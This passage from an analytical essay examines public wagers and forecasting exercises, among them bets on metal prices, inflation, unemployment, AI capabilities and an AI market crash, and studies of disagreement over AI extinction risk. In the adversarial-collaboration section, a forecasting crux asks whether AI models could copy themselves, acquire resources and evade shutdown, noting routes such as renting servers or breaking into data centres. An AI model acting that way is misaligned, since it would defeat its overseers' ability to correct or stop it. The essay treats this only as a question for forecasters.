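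| Grilo risks | Implied probability | Manheim's expected gain | Grilo's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 33% | $80 | $850 |
| $3,000 | 25% | $440 | $800 |
| $4,000 | 20% | $800 | $750 |

Both men would expect to gain at any of these prices, so the agreed price mainly reflects who bargained better. An observer who took 33% as the midpoint between their estimates would have greatly overestimated that midpoint.

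Two commenters complained that the odds made the bet less informative. Thomas Kwa noticed that Grilo was willing to offer the same odds for 2029, when AI would have had two more years to affect employment. He inferred that Manheim should have got at least 3:1 for 2027, and that the community would have learned more from those odds about where the midpoint lay. Dan Keys wanted people to make only bets that they considered very profitable. He thought some people are so eager to bet on their beliefs that they accept odds at which they expect to gain almost nothing, so others learn much less from the bet.

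Manheim also described the bet as a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he was right. If a dollar mattered one and a half times as much to him when unemployment was high, he would break even at a 25% chance of high unemployment instead of 33%. Only part of his forecast concerned the power of AI, as he was also worried about US economic policy and the growing risk of a recession. He thought that if AI companies kept doing well, people would probably lose jobs to AI, and if the companies did badly, the stock market would crash. He could therefore win the bet in either case.

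### What does a refusal show?

Caplan takes a general refusal to bet as an admission of ignorance. Another Econlib writer compares this to boys who dare a classmate to pull a girl's ponytail and taunt him for being afraid when he refuses. He might be afraid, but he might also be polite or kind.

Kwa's refusal of a different bet shows that people can have several reasons for declining one. He had said there was more than a 25% chance that world energy consumption would rise by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered him $12,000 against $4,000, which breaks even at 25%. Kwa replied that he expected to profit but would not take the bet. He thought that financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion. He suggested a smaller bet at even odds, with a deadline of 2045. If he meant what he wrote,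 he refused because of the bet's odds and size, and his forecast had not changed.

A large stake alone can deter someone who disagrees from betting. Saar Wilf, who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, runs Rootclaim, a project that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of disputed claims. He offers to bet $100,000 against anyone who rejects its conclusions. *Rootclaim*, on Scene Wiki, an unofficial archive of Alexander's writing, gives his reasons for not accepting. Rootclaim had concluded that vitamin D helped to treat Covid, and Alexander thought that it probably did not. He was tempted to bet but considered $100,000 too much, so he offered to make the same bet for less.

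He then discussed the evidence with Wilf, and his confidence that vitamin D did not work fell from 75% to between 66% and 70%. At even odds, his expected gain would still have been between $32,000 and $40,000. They could not agree on terms, which Alexander attributed to his "relatively high level of loss aversion". If losing a dollar hurts someone twice as much as winning one pleases them, they need a 67% chance of winning to make an even bet worthwhile. Alexander's estimate was close to that, so his refusal was consistent with believing that Rootclaim was probably wrong.

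Peter Miller, a programmer and mountaineer, did accept the challenge, betting $100,000 that Covid had not leaked from a laboratory. He was more than 90% convinced of this, and the stake was a large part of his net worth. Two judges would hear a debate, and Miller thought each was 80% likely to side with him. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both would vote against him was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. He may have underestimated the risk, because both judges would hear the same arguments, and anything that misled one might mislead the other. He most feared that he would sleep badly and perform poorly, which would have had nothing to do with where the virus came from.

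A stake of this size therefore selects for people who are very confident or unusually comfortable with risk. It also favours a rich challenger, who can name a sum that is minor to him but frightening to his critics, then treat their silence as an admission. A refusal is not always final, however. Alexander reported that Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of Covid vaccines, had offered $500,000 bets on the vaccines and then backed out when Rootclaim accepted. Alexander later reported that Kirsch and Rootclaim had officially agreed to a $1 million debate.

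One of the Econlib commenters makes a better case for taking refusals seriously. The commenter argues that people who won't risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim, because they aren't confident enough in it, should not use it to justify a policy that restricts other people's freedom. This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands drastic action because they are certain of what AI will do. It has less force against someone who supports precautions because they see a 10% chance of disaster, since that person should refuse to bet on disaster at even odds.

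Refusing a bet is better evidence that someone doubts their own claim when the challenger has removed the other possible reasons to refuse. Someone who claims a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2033, but turns down a bet risking $50 to win $200 on clear terms with a trustworthy opponent, has little reason to object to the size of the stake or the odds. They might still dislike gambling, which the challenger can check by asking for a written probability instead.

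## What happened when earlier bets came due?

Most people who lost well-known bets of this kind paid and admitted a mistake. Few gave up the larger view that had led them to bet, and some had good reasons for keeping it.

### Five metals over ten years

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet on his warnings about scarcity. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. Simon expected people to find substitutes and new supplies. With help from two colleagues, Ehrlich chose five metals: copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Marketplace (2025), he would win if their inflation-adjusted prices rose between September 1980 and September 1990. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, and the loser would pay the change in the metals' total value.

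All five metals were cheaper at the end of the decade, even before adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07 because the $1,000 of metals had lost about 58% of its real value. Ehrlich complained that Simon had goaded him into betting on something of little environmental importance, and the two never agreed on terms for a rematch.

Textbooks and newspaper columns have often presented the result as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested this in *Luck or Skill?* by running the same bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of the 25-year periods. The decade he and Simon bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

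This shows that Simon was lucky with his dates, but it is weaker evidence that metals are becoming scarcer. The 98 periods overlap, so a single price boom can win many of them for Ehrlich, and the data contain only ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count by decade in which Simon won five out of ten by large margins and also won a bet on the century as a whole. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner follows four of the five metals and finds that copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, while nickel and tin cost less. Compared with 1900, the two that cost less are copper and nickel.

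Metal prices also depend on recessions, wars, cartels and speculation, so even a reliable forecast of them would have settled only part of the two men's disagreement. A person could expect tin to be cheap and still worry about soil, forests and fisheries.

### Inflation that stayed below 10%

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve created money on an unprecedented scale to buy assets from banks. The economist Robert Murphy expected this to cause severe inflation. He belongs to the Austrian school, which blames booms and slumps on central banks that keep interest rates too low. *Update on My Inflation Bets* (Murphy 2011) gives the terms of two bets he made at even odds. He would win $500 from the economist David Henderson if consumer prices rose by 10% in any twelve months before January 2013, and $100 from Caplan if they did so before January 2016.

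Murphy lost both bets by a wide margin. The inflation rate had reached only about 4% by the time the Henderson bet ended. Caplan (2016) calculated that prices rose by 9.5% in total between January 2010 and November 2015, less than Murphy needed in a single year. A longer deadline would not have helped him, because inflation after the pandemic peaked at about 9% in 2022.

Murphy accepted the results. "I screwed up," he wrote on the last day of 2012, and in *My Inflation Bet* (2016) he announced that he was posting Caplan's cheque. In an Econlib (2012) post, Caplan praised Murphy for not claiming to have been "really right".

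But Murphy thought his theory might have survived. In *Murphy Inflation Smackdown*, Murphy (2012) argues that the Federal Reserve had pushed prices up, but from a lower starting point than he had expected, because they would otherwise have fallen. He compared himself to Christina Romer, an economic adviser to President Obama. Unemployment had risen far above her forecast for an economy with a stimulus package, and her defenders said she had misjudged the severity of the recession, not the effect of the stimulus. DeLong, who had attacked Murphy over the bet, replied that he agreed about prices, which he thought would have been about 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had done less.

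So Murphy and Henderson agreed on what the policy had done to prices, and their bet could not have tested that, because nobody can observe what prices would have been if the Federal Reserve had done nothing. The bet also did not divide free-market economists from their critics, since Henderson favours free markets about as strongly as Murphy does. Steve Horwitz, another Austrian economist, pointed out that someone with Murphy's theory should have taken Henderson's side if they expected banks to hold on to the new money.

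In 2014 Murphy explained his error in more detail in a contribution to *Whatever Happened to Inflation?*, by Doherty, Schiff and colleagues. He had expected investors and banks to share his fears within a year or two and start moving their money. Instead, the banks left their money at the Federal Reserve, which paid them interest. He was still confident that a "day of price inflation reckoning" was coming, though he had no way to tell when. Without a date, his new forecast was much harder to prove wrong than his earlier one.

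Caplan's win is little evidence for any theory of inflation of his own, because he did not rely on one. He looked at the price of TIPS, US government bonds that protect their owners against inflation, which implied that investors expected very little inflation. He concluded, "Don't bet against the TIPS market." One of his readers wondered why Murphy had accepted even odds when he could have gotten far better ones in the financial markets. Even if Murphy was right to worry about inflation, he could still have made a bad bet by accepting those odds.

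### Cowen's ten dollars

Cowen, who thinks bets have no epistemic value, lost one to Caplan on US unemployment. Under the terms quoted in an Econlib (2016) post, Cowen would pay Caplan $10 if the rate fell below 5% at any time before September 2033, and otherwise Caplan would pay Cowen $1. To expect to break even, Cowen needed to be about 91% sure that the rate would stay at 5% or higher for twenty years.

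The unemployment rate fell to 4.9% in January 2016, almost 18 years before the bet's deadline. Caplan had based his side of the bet on a pattern in the figures since 1948, in which unemployment jumps unpredictably and then usually falls by about one percentage point a year. It had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he expected it to reach 5% by January 2015, but it took a year longer.

In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), Cowen admitted that he had been wrong to stress unemployment over other indicators. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. The share of the population with jobs had recovered much less, and wages were weak. Cowen said he still did not understand why the indicators diverged, but he gladly paid the ten dollars he had lost.

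He also said the episode showed what was wrong with betting on ideas. Betting ties people to a position and makes them root for an outcome. When the bet ends, people focus on who gained status, and the winner celebrates when he should be questioning his assumptions. Cowen felt he had won "in a funny way", because he was the only one of them admitting what he had got wrong.

Caplan answered each complaint in another Econlib post. He agreed that bets tie people to positions, but only by making them state those positions clearly. He saw no harm in rooting for a result that neither side could influence. Losing the bet did not prove Cowen's theory wrong, he argued, but it was an "ironclad reason" to have less confidence in it. He accepted that broader questions remained open and objected only to changing the subject before anyone had absorbed the answer to the narrow one.

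Several readers thought the rule had helped Caplan, because a single month below 5% was enough. One of them wrote that if unemployment had gone straight back up and stayed there, Caplan would have won the bet but lost the argument. The August 2026 growth bet has a similar rule, under which one qualifying quarter settles it. Later events also favoured Caplan. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, the measure Cowen wished he had chosen, took longer to recover but had returned to its level before the financial crisis by the end of that year.

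### Sceptics who lost to AI

Ehrlich, Murphy and Cowen all lost their bets because they expected the economy to depart from its usual path, as did Srinivasan, who bet on hyperinflation. The people who lost bets on what AI would be able to do had instead expected too little change.

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven achievements and offered to bet that no more than one of them would happen by a deadline. A reader, Tomás B., bet them $500 at even odds, with a deadline of the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on a version that ran until 2030.

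The table gives Barnett's own later view of each condition and its position in October 2026.

| Condition | Barnett's later view | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Too easy, since guessing scores 25% | Average scores are far above 80%, but errors in the answer key make "every subject" doubtful |
| A training run that uses 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | He would lose if the existing trend lasted another 3.5 years | The $1 billion version has probably happened, but companies publish too little to prove it |
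| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need little insight | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Faulty, because wrong programs could pass | Probably within reach, but AI companies now report harder tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Easier than he had thought | Met in July 2025 |
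| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Still a good choice | Companies have shown robots handling dishes, but not with the published speed and error rate that the terms require |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Too easy, since most people drive further than that in their lives | Not shown, because Tesla's crash figures omit mistakes that a driver corrected |

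Two conditions had clearly come true before the first deadline, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets even on a strict reading. The two conditions about the physical world have gone unmet the longest, partly because they require unusually detailed evidence. But the original LessWrong post had also predicted this. It said a dangerous AI might be excellent at writing software and still be poor at driving, which requires a much better understanding of video and movement.

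Barnett conceded before the deadline, in March 2023, within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Besiroglu followed in December. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, because GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU was an average, and he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he expected to lose, and thought that if he won, it would be on an uninteresting technicality. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to return it if AI turned out to progress more slowly after all.

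Barnett criticized himself for how he had chosen the conditions. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had described the problems as difficult and reported that the best AI scored only 6.9%. When Barnett finally downloaded the problems, he found many were routine, and that the low score came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. At first he concluded that the test was easy, not that AI was surprisingly good, and moved his forecast for AGI by only a few years.

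Barnett changed his mind more than anyone else in this section who lost a bet. Over about two years, his median date for AI that could score very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that losing the bet should have persuaded him to accept the dates in the original post, 2025 to 2029. Barnett disagreed because he thought regulation or war could delay the effects of very capable software for a long time. He had always thought that a wide gap separated passing tests from transforming the economy, and a bet about tests could not show that he was wrong about that.

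Critics had also questioned whether the offer tested the claim it was answering, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept an even-odds bet. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone with that view should consider them much more likely than 30%. That was fair, but it meant that his opponents could win even if dangerous AI was not close. He had thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, and took it because the odds were good. Another reader wondered whether the low number of takers meant that people did not believe their own short timelines. Barnett thought that most of them had not noticed how easy his conditions were to meet.

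Caplan lost a bet to Barnett on a similar question. ChatGPT had earned a D on one of Caplan's economics midterms, and in January 2023 he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, and he lost the bet years before its deadline. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had been crying wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. But he didn't change his forecast for the economy, and in his later bet with Karnofsky he still compared AI to electricity. His views are consistent, since passing an economics exam is very different from quadrupling world output, but his loss is a reason to be more cautious about his sense of what AI will be able to do next.

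Christiano and Yudkowsky bet no money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer when it happened in July 2025, though he had also thought it unlikely. Of the losers discussed in this section, only Christiano had written down in advance how losing would change his other forecasts.

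### An AI crash by the end of 2026

A bet on an AI market crash still has almost three months to run, but the result is no longer in much doubt. Remmelt Ellen expects AI companies to run out of investors because they spend too much on data centres for products that rivals can copy cheaply. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, expects people to keep paying for AI as it gradually improves. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. The bet breaks even at a 16.7% chance of a crash, and a crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

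- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, earns less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter.

None of these thresholds is close to being met. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At that pace, the company takes in $1.6 billion in about a month. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) implies that Anthropic now takes in $400 million in a little over two days. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), so its sales would have to fall by more than 90% to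 reach the threshold.

The two AI companies have therefore already earned far more in 2026 than the thresholds for the whole year, and both also passed them in 2025. Even if Nvidia's sales collapsed before Christmas, only one condition could be met. Ellen could win only if something like an enormous accounting fraud were discovered. Abramovitch had thought he was most likely to lose through fraud or turmoil at one of the companies.

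A smaller crash would not have counted. OpenAI's revenue could have fallen by nine-tenths from $20 billion and stayed above its threshold. Share prices could have halved, or investors could have stopped funding new data centres, without affecting the result. When a reader pointed out that the conditions did not match Ellen's own forecast, he agreed that they were "rather indirect". He thought a crash would most likely reduce investment, while customers would mostly keep paying for their subscriptions.

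They had tried to find a measure of investment. Ellen suggested the amount of venture capital going into AI, but Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates or tariffs. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen worried that the company would avoid selling shares at a lower price, like homeowners who refuse to sell in a slump. Ellen also wanted long odds, and he had to accept stricter conditions to get them.

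Ellen first put his chance of winning at about one in four, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Eleven days after he and Abramovitch announced the bet, he had lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, which gave Abramovitch an expected gain of $3,800. Ellen kept to the terms and still considered a crash fairly likely by 2029. His loss will be good evidence that AI companies did not lose most of their customers by 2026, but he had already thought it unlikely that they would.

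### A pandemic with a disputed cause

In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a $400 bet for charity. Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in an event starting by the end of 2020. In the definitions Ostertag quotes from Rees, bioerror has the same effect as a terror attack but comes "from inadvertence rather than evil intent", and casualties ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. The bettors would use the highest count from three health authorities.

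Covid-19 easily caused enough casualties to meet the threshold in Rees's bet. By the science writer Matt Ridley's figures, it had killed at least half a million people by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The result depended on how the pandemic began, which Rees had defined much less carefully than its size. He was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and wrong if it came from an animal.

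In a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker explained that neither man had expected the cause to be so hard to establish. They soon agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was not strong enough to settle the bet. In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

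None of the agencies had done so when Ridley wrote about the bet shortly before the deadline, and he expected Rees to pay. But they had not endorsed an animal origin either. The list included the Chinese agency and a British body that no longer existed. Most of the agencies had taken no position, and the rule counted that as a win for Pinker.

Pinker told Ridley that he would "now go with .6 for the lab leak". He expected to win the bet even though he thought it more likely than not that he should lose. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory, so he and Pinker ended up closer on the facts than their bet suggests. Pinker wrote that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

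The origin of Covid is still unresolved. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, concludes that the evidence strongly favours an origin in research, but forecasters with strong records lean the other way. Alexander, who had once considered $100,000 too much to risk on a bet, won $250,000 by predicting that they would continue to do so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, he explains that the bet was about whether two years of new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters towards a laboratory leak, and their view hardly changed. He admits that he was betting at least as much on how rarely decisive evidence appears four to six years after an event as on where the virus came from.

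Nobody could establish the fact at issue in either bet, so one was settled on agencies' statements and the other on forecasters' opinions, which were easier to observe. A bet that requires AI to have caused a disaster could face the same difficulty. Moll and MacAskill avoided it by leaving the cause out of their bet.

### What a perfect record is worth

By November 2019 Caplan had won 19 public bets and lost none, according to a post of his quoted in *This betting victory brings my record to 19 wins, 0 losses* (2019). In the latest, he bet the economist John Quiggin $100 that unemployment in 15 European countries would average at least 1.5 percentage points more than in the United States from 2009 to 2018. Someone who bets only against unusual events can easily build a record this impressive.

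Suppose that ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. Someone who bets against all of them, without knowing anything about any of them, wins every bet with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Six out of ten such people would have a perfect record. If the events tended to happen together, as booms and crashes do, more would. In the extreme case, where either all ten events happen or none does, 95% of people would have a perfect record.

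The record is also weak evidence that the winner judged the risks correctly. If each event had a 1% chance, the probability of ten wins would be 90%, and if each had a 10% chance, it would still be 35%. Suppose the true chance is 10%, but the bettor believes it is 5% and risks $95 to win $5 each time. The bettor would lose $5 per bet on average, yet about one in three people who made this mistake would win all ten bets and gain $50.

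Someone who correctly gives each of ten unusual events a 5% chance, and bets on all of them at fair odds of 1:19, has a 60% chance of losing all ten bets. Ten such losses would therefore be almost no evidence of overconfidence. Murphy's two losses at even odds do show that he was overconfident, because those bets were worth taking only if 10% inflation was more likely than not.

The odds therefore matter more than the number of wins. Caplan won ten times his stake from Cowen, and that should count for more than winning an even-odds bet that the world will stay much the same. His loss to Barnett matters because the bet was about AI, which he badly underestimated despite his long record of bets on unemployment and inflation.

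| Bet | Deadline | Winner | Loser's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Ehrlich on metal prices | 1990 | Simon | Paid, but called the subject unimportant |
| Murphy and Henderson on 10% inflation | 2013 | Henderson | Admitted the mistake, but still expected high inflation one day |
| Murphy and Caplan on 10% inflation | 2016 | Caplan | Paid |
| Cowen and Caplan on unemployment below 5% | 2033 | Caplan, in 2016 | Paid, and said he had chosen the wrong indicator |
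| Barnett and Besiroglu on seven AI achievements | 2026 and 2030 | Tomás B. and Helm-Burger, in 2023 | Conceded early, and Barnett moved his forecasts forward |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold | 2025 | Yudkowsky, who gave it the higher chance | Confirmed the result, having said in advance how it would affect his views |
| Caplan and Barnett on economics exams | 2029 | Barnett | Took AI more seriously, but kept his economic forecast |
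| Rees and Pinker on a biological disaster | 2020, later 2024 | Pinker, under the substitute rule | Thought a laboratory leak more likely than not, as Pinker did |
| Ellen and Abramovitch on an AI crash | End of 2026 | Almost certainly Abramovitch | Had already halved his estimate, but still expects a crash |

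## Do forecasting tournaments and joint studies of disagreement work better?

Someone in a forecasting tournament can give an outcome a 3% chance without finding an opponent or agreeing on odds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

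The arguments persuaded few people. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about extinction, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The AI specialists' extinction estimate was eight times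 the superforecasters', but the groups' overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, while specialists gave 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

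### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing models design studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began that search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers selected participants this way, the gap between the groups does not measure how far experts in general disagree.

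The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for about an hour's work each.

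After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI, which had little to do with the study. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

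Sceptics could not consistently have expected their estimates to change much. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that later evidence will raise it to 1%.

### How much is a crux worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues value a question by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer should remove on average. If the person gives catastrophe a probability *p*, their uncertainty is

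*H*(*p*) = −*p* × log *p* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*),

which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. If the crux has a probability *c* of happening, its value is

*H*(*p*) − [*c* × *H*(*p* if it happens) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p* if it does not)].

Alice, an invented forecaster, puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 2, her uncertainty is 0.722 now and would average 0.707 once she knew the answer, so she should expect the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty. This is close to the value of the best questions for the concerned group as a whole. Even when a question is about an alarming event, the answer may not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In an example from the Forecasting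 Research Institute, Eve gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but her estimate of AI doom is 3% whether or not it happens.

Another calculation shows how far an answer should narrow the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The organisers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. In the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

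| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The method combines the two forecasts of the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap after the answer is then

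0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap, presumably because their formula measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect in advance to become less worried. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. In the more likely case, where evaluators don't find the abilities, the gap narrows mainly because Yael becomes somewhat less worried, while Blake hardly moves.

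The wording could also cause trouble in 2030. A sceptic called James pointed out that a model might have these abilities in a very weak form, and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Evading shutdown might mean renting servers from several companies or breaking into a secure data centre, which is much harder.

### Growth was a good bet but would not narrow the gap

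Near-term economic growth was a poor crux. The organisers asked whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the answer had no value for the median person in each group. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and many did not think 4% growth would be very surprising.

They also asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, a threshold much closer to the one in the August 2026 bet. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. The sceptics' ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%. If the bettors had set the break-even probability at 13%, all 22 people would have had a reason to bet, with everyone in the concerned group betting that such growth would happen and every sceptic betting that it wouldn't.

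But they disagreed about what such growth would show about the danger. Ten said it would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, five would worry more and six would worry less. One of the six, Stella, thought it would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI. Hank, a sceptic, thought that a world sharing the same AI technology might be more vulnerable when something went wrong. For the median pair, learning whether such growth had happened would on average widen the gap between their risk estimates by about 5%.

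For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group rated only one question as more informative, the one about 15% growth by 2070. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

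The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in most economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Both dates are well after 2033, so a bet that ends that year can do little to settle this disagreement.

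Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, whose subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

A survey can separate two questions that a growth bet combines: how capable AI will become, and what capable AI will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put both to 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave their overall forecasts, and then what they expected if AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

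Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual US growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
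| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts make almost identical overall forecasts for this decade, and only their forecasts conditional on AI progress show how differently they think about powerful AI. Even in the rapid scenario, where machines could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth in the late 2040s to be only one percentage point above the usual forecast. The economists were also very unsure, with a median 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1% to 7% for growth in those years under that scenario. The AI experts' range was 2.3% to 9.3%.

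Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement in experts' long-run forecasts concerned the economic effects of highly capable AI, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. This matters for the August bet, which Moll could win either because AI disappoints or because it becomes extraordinarily capable and the economy absorbs it slowly. Recorded conditional forecasts would distinguish between these outcomes, which the bet alone would not do.

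The employment forecasts include job losses that deBoer's list could miss. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs, and much of the rest to an ageing population. If the people who lost those jobs stopped looking for work, unemployment might stay far below 18%.

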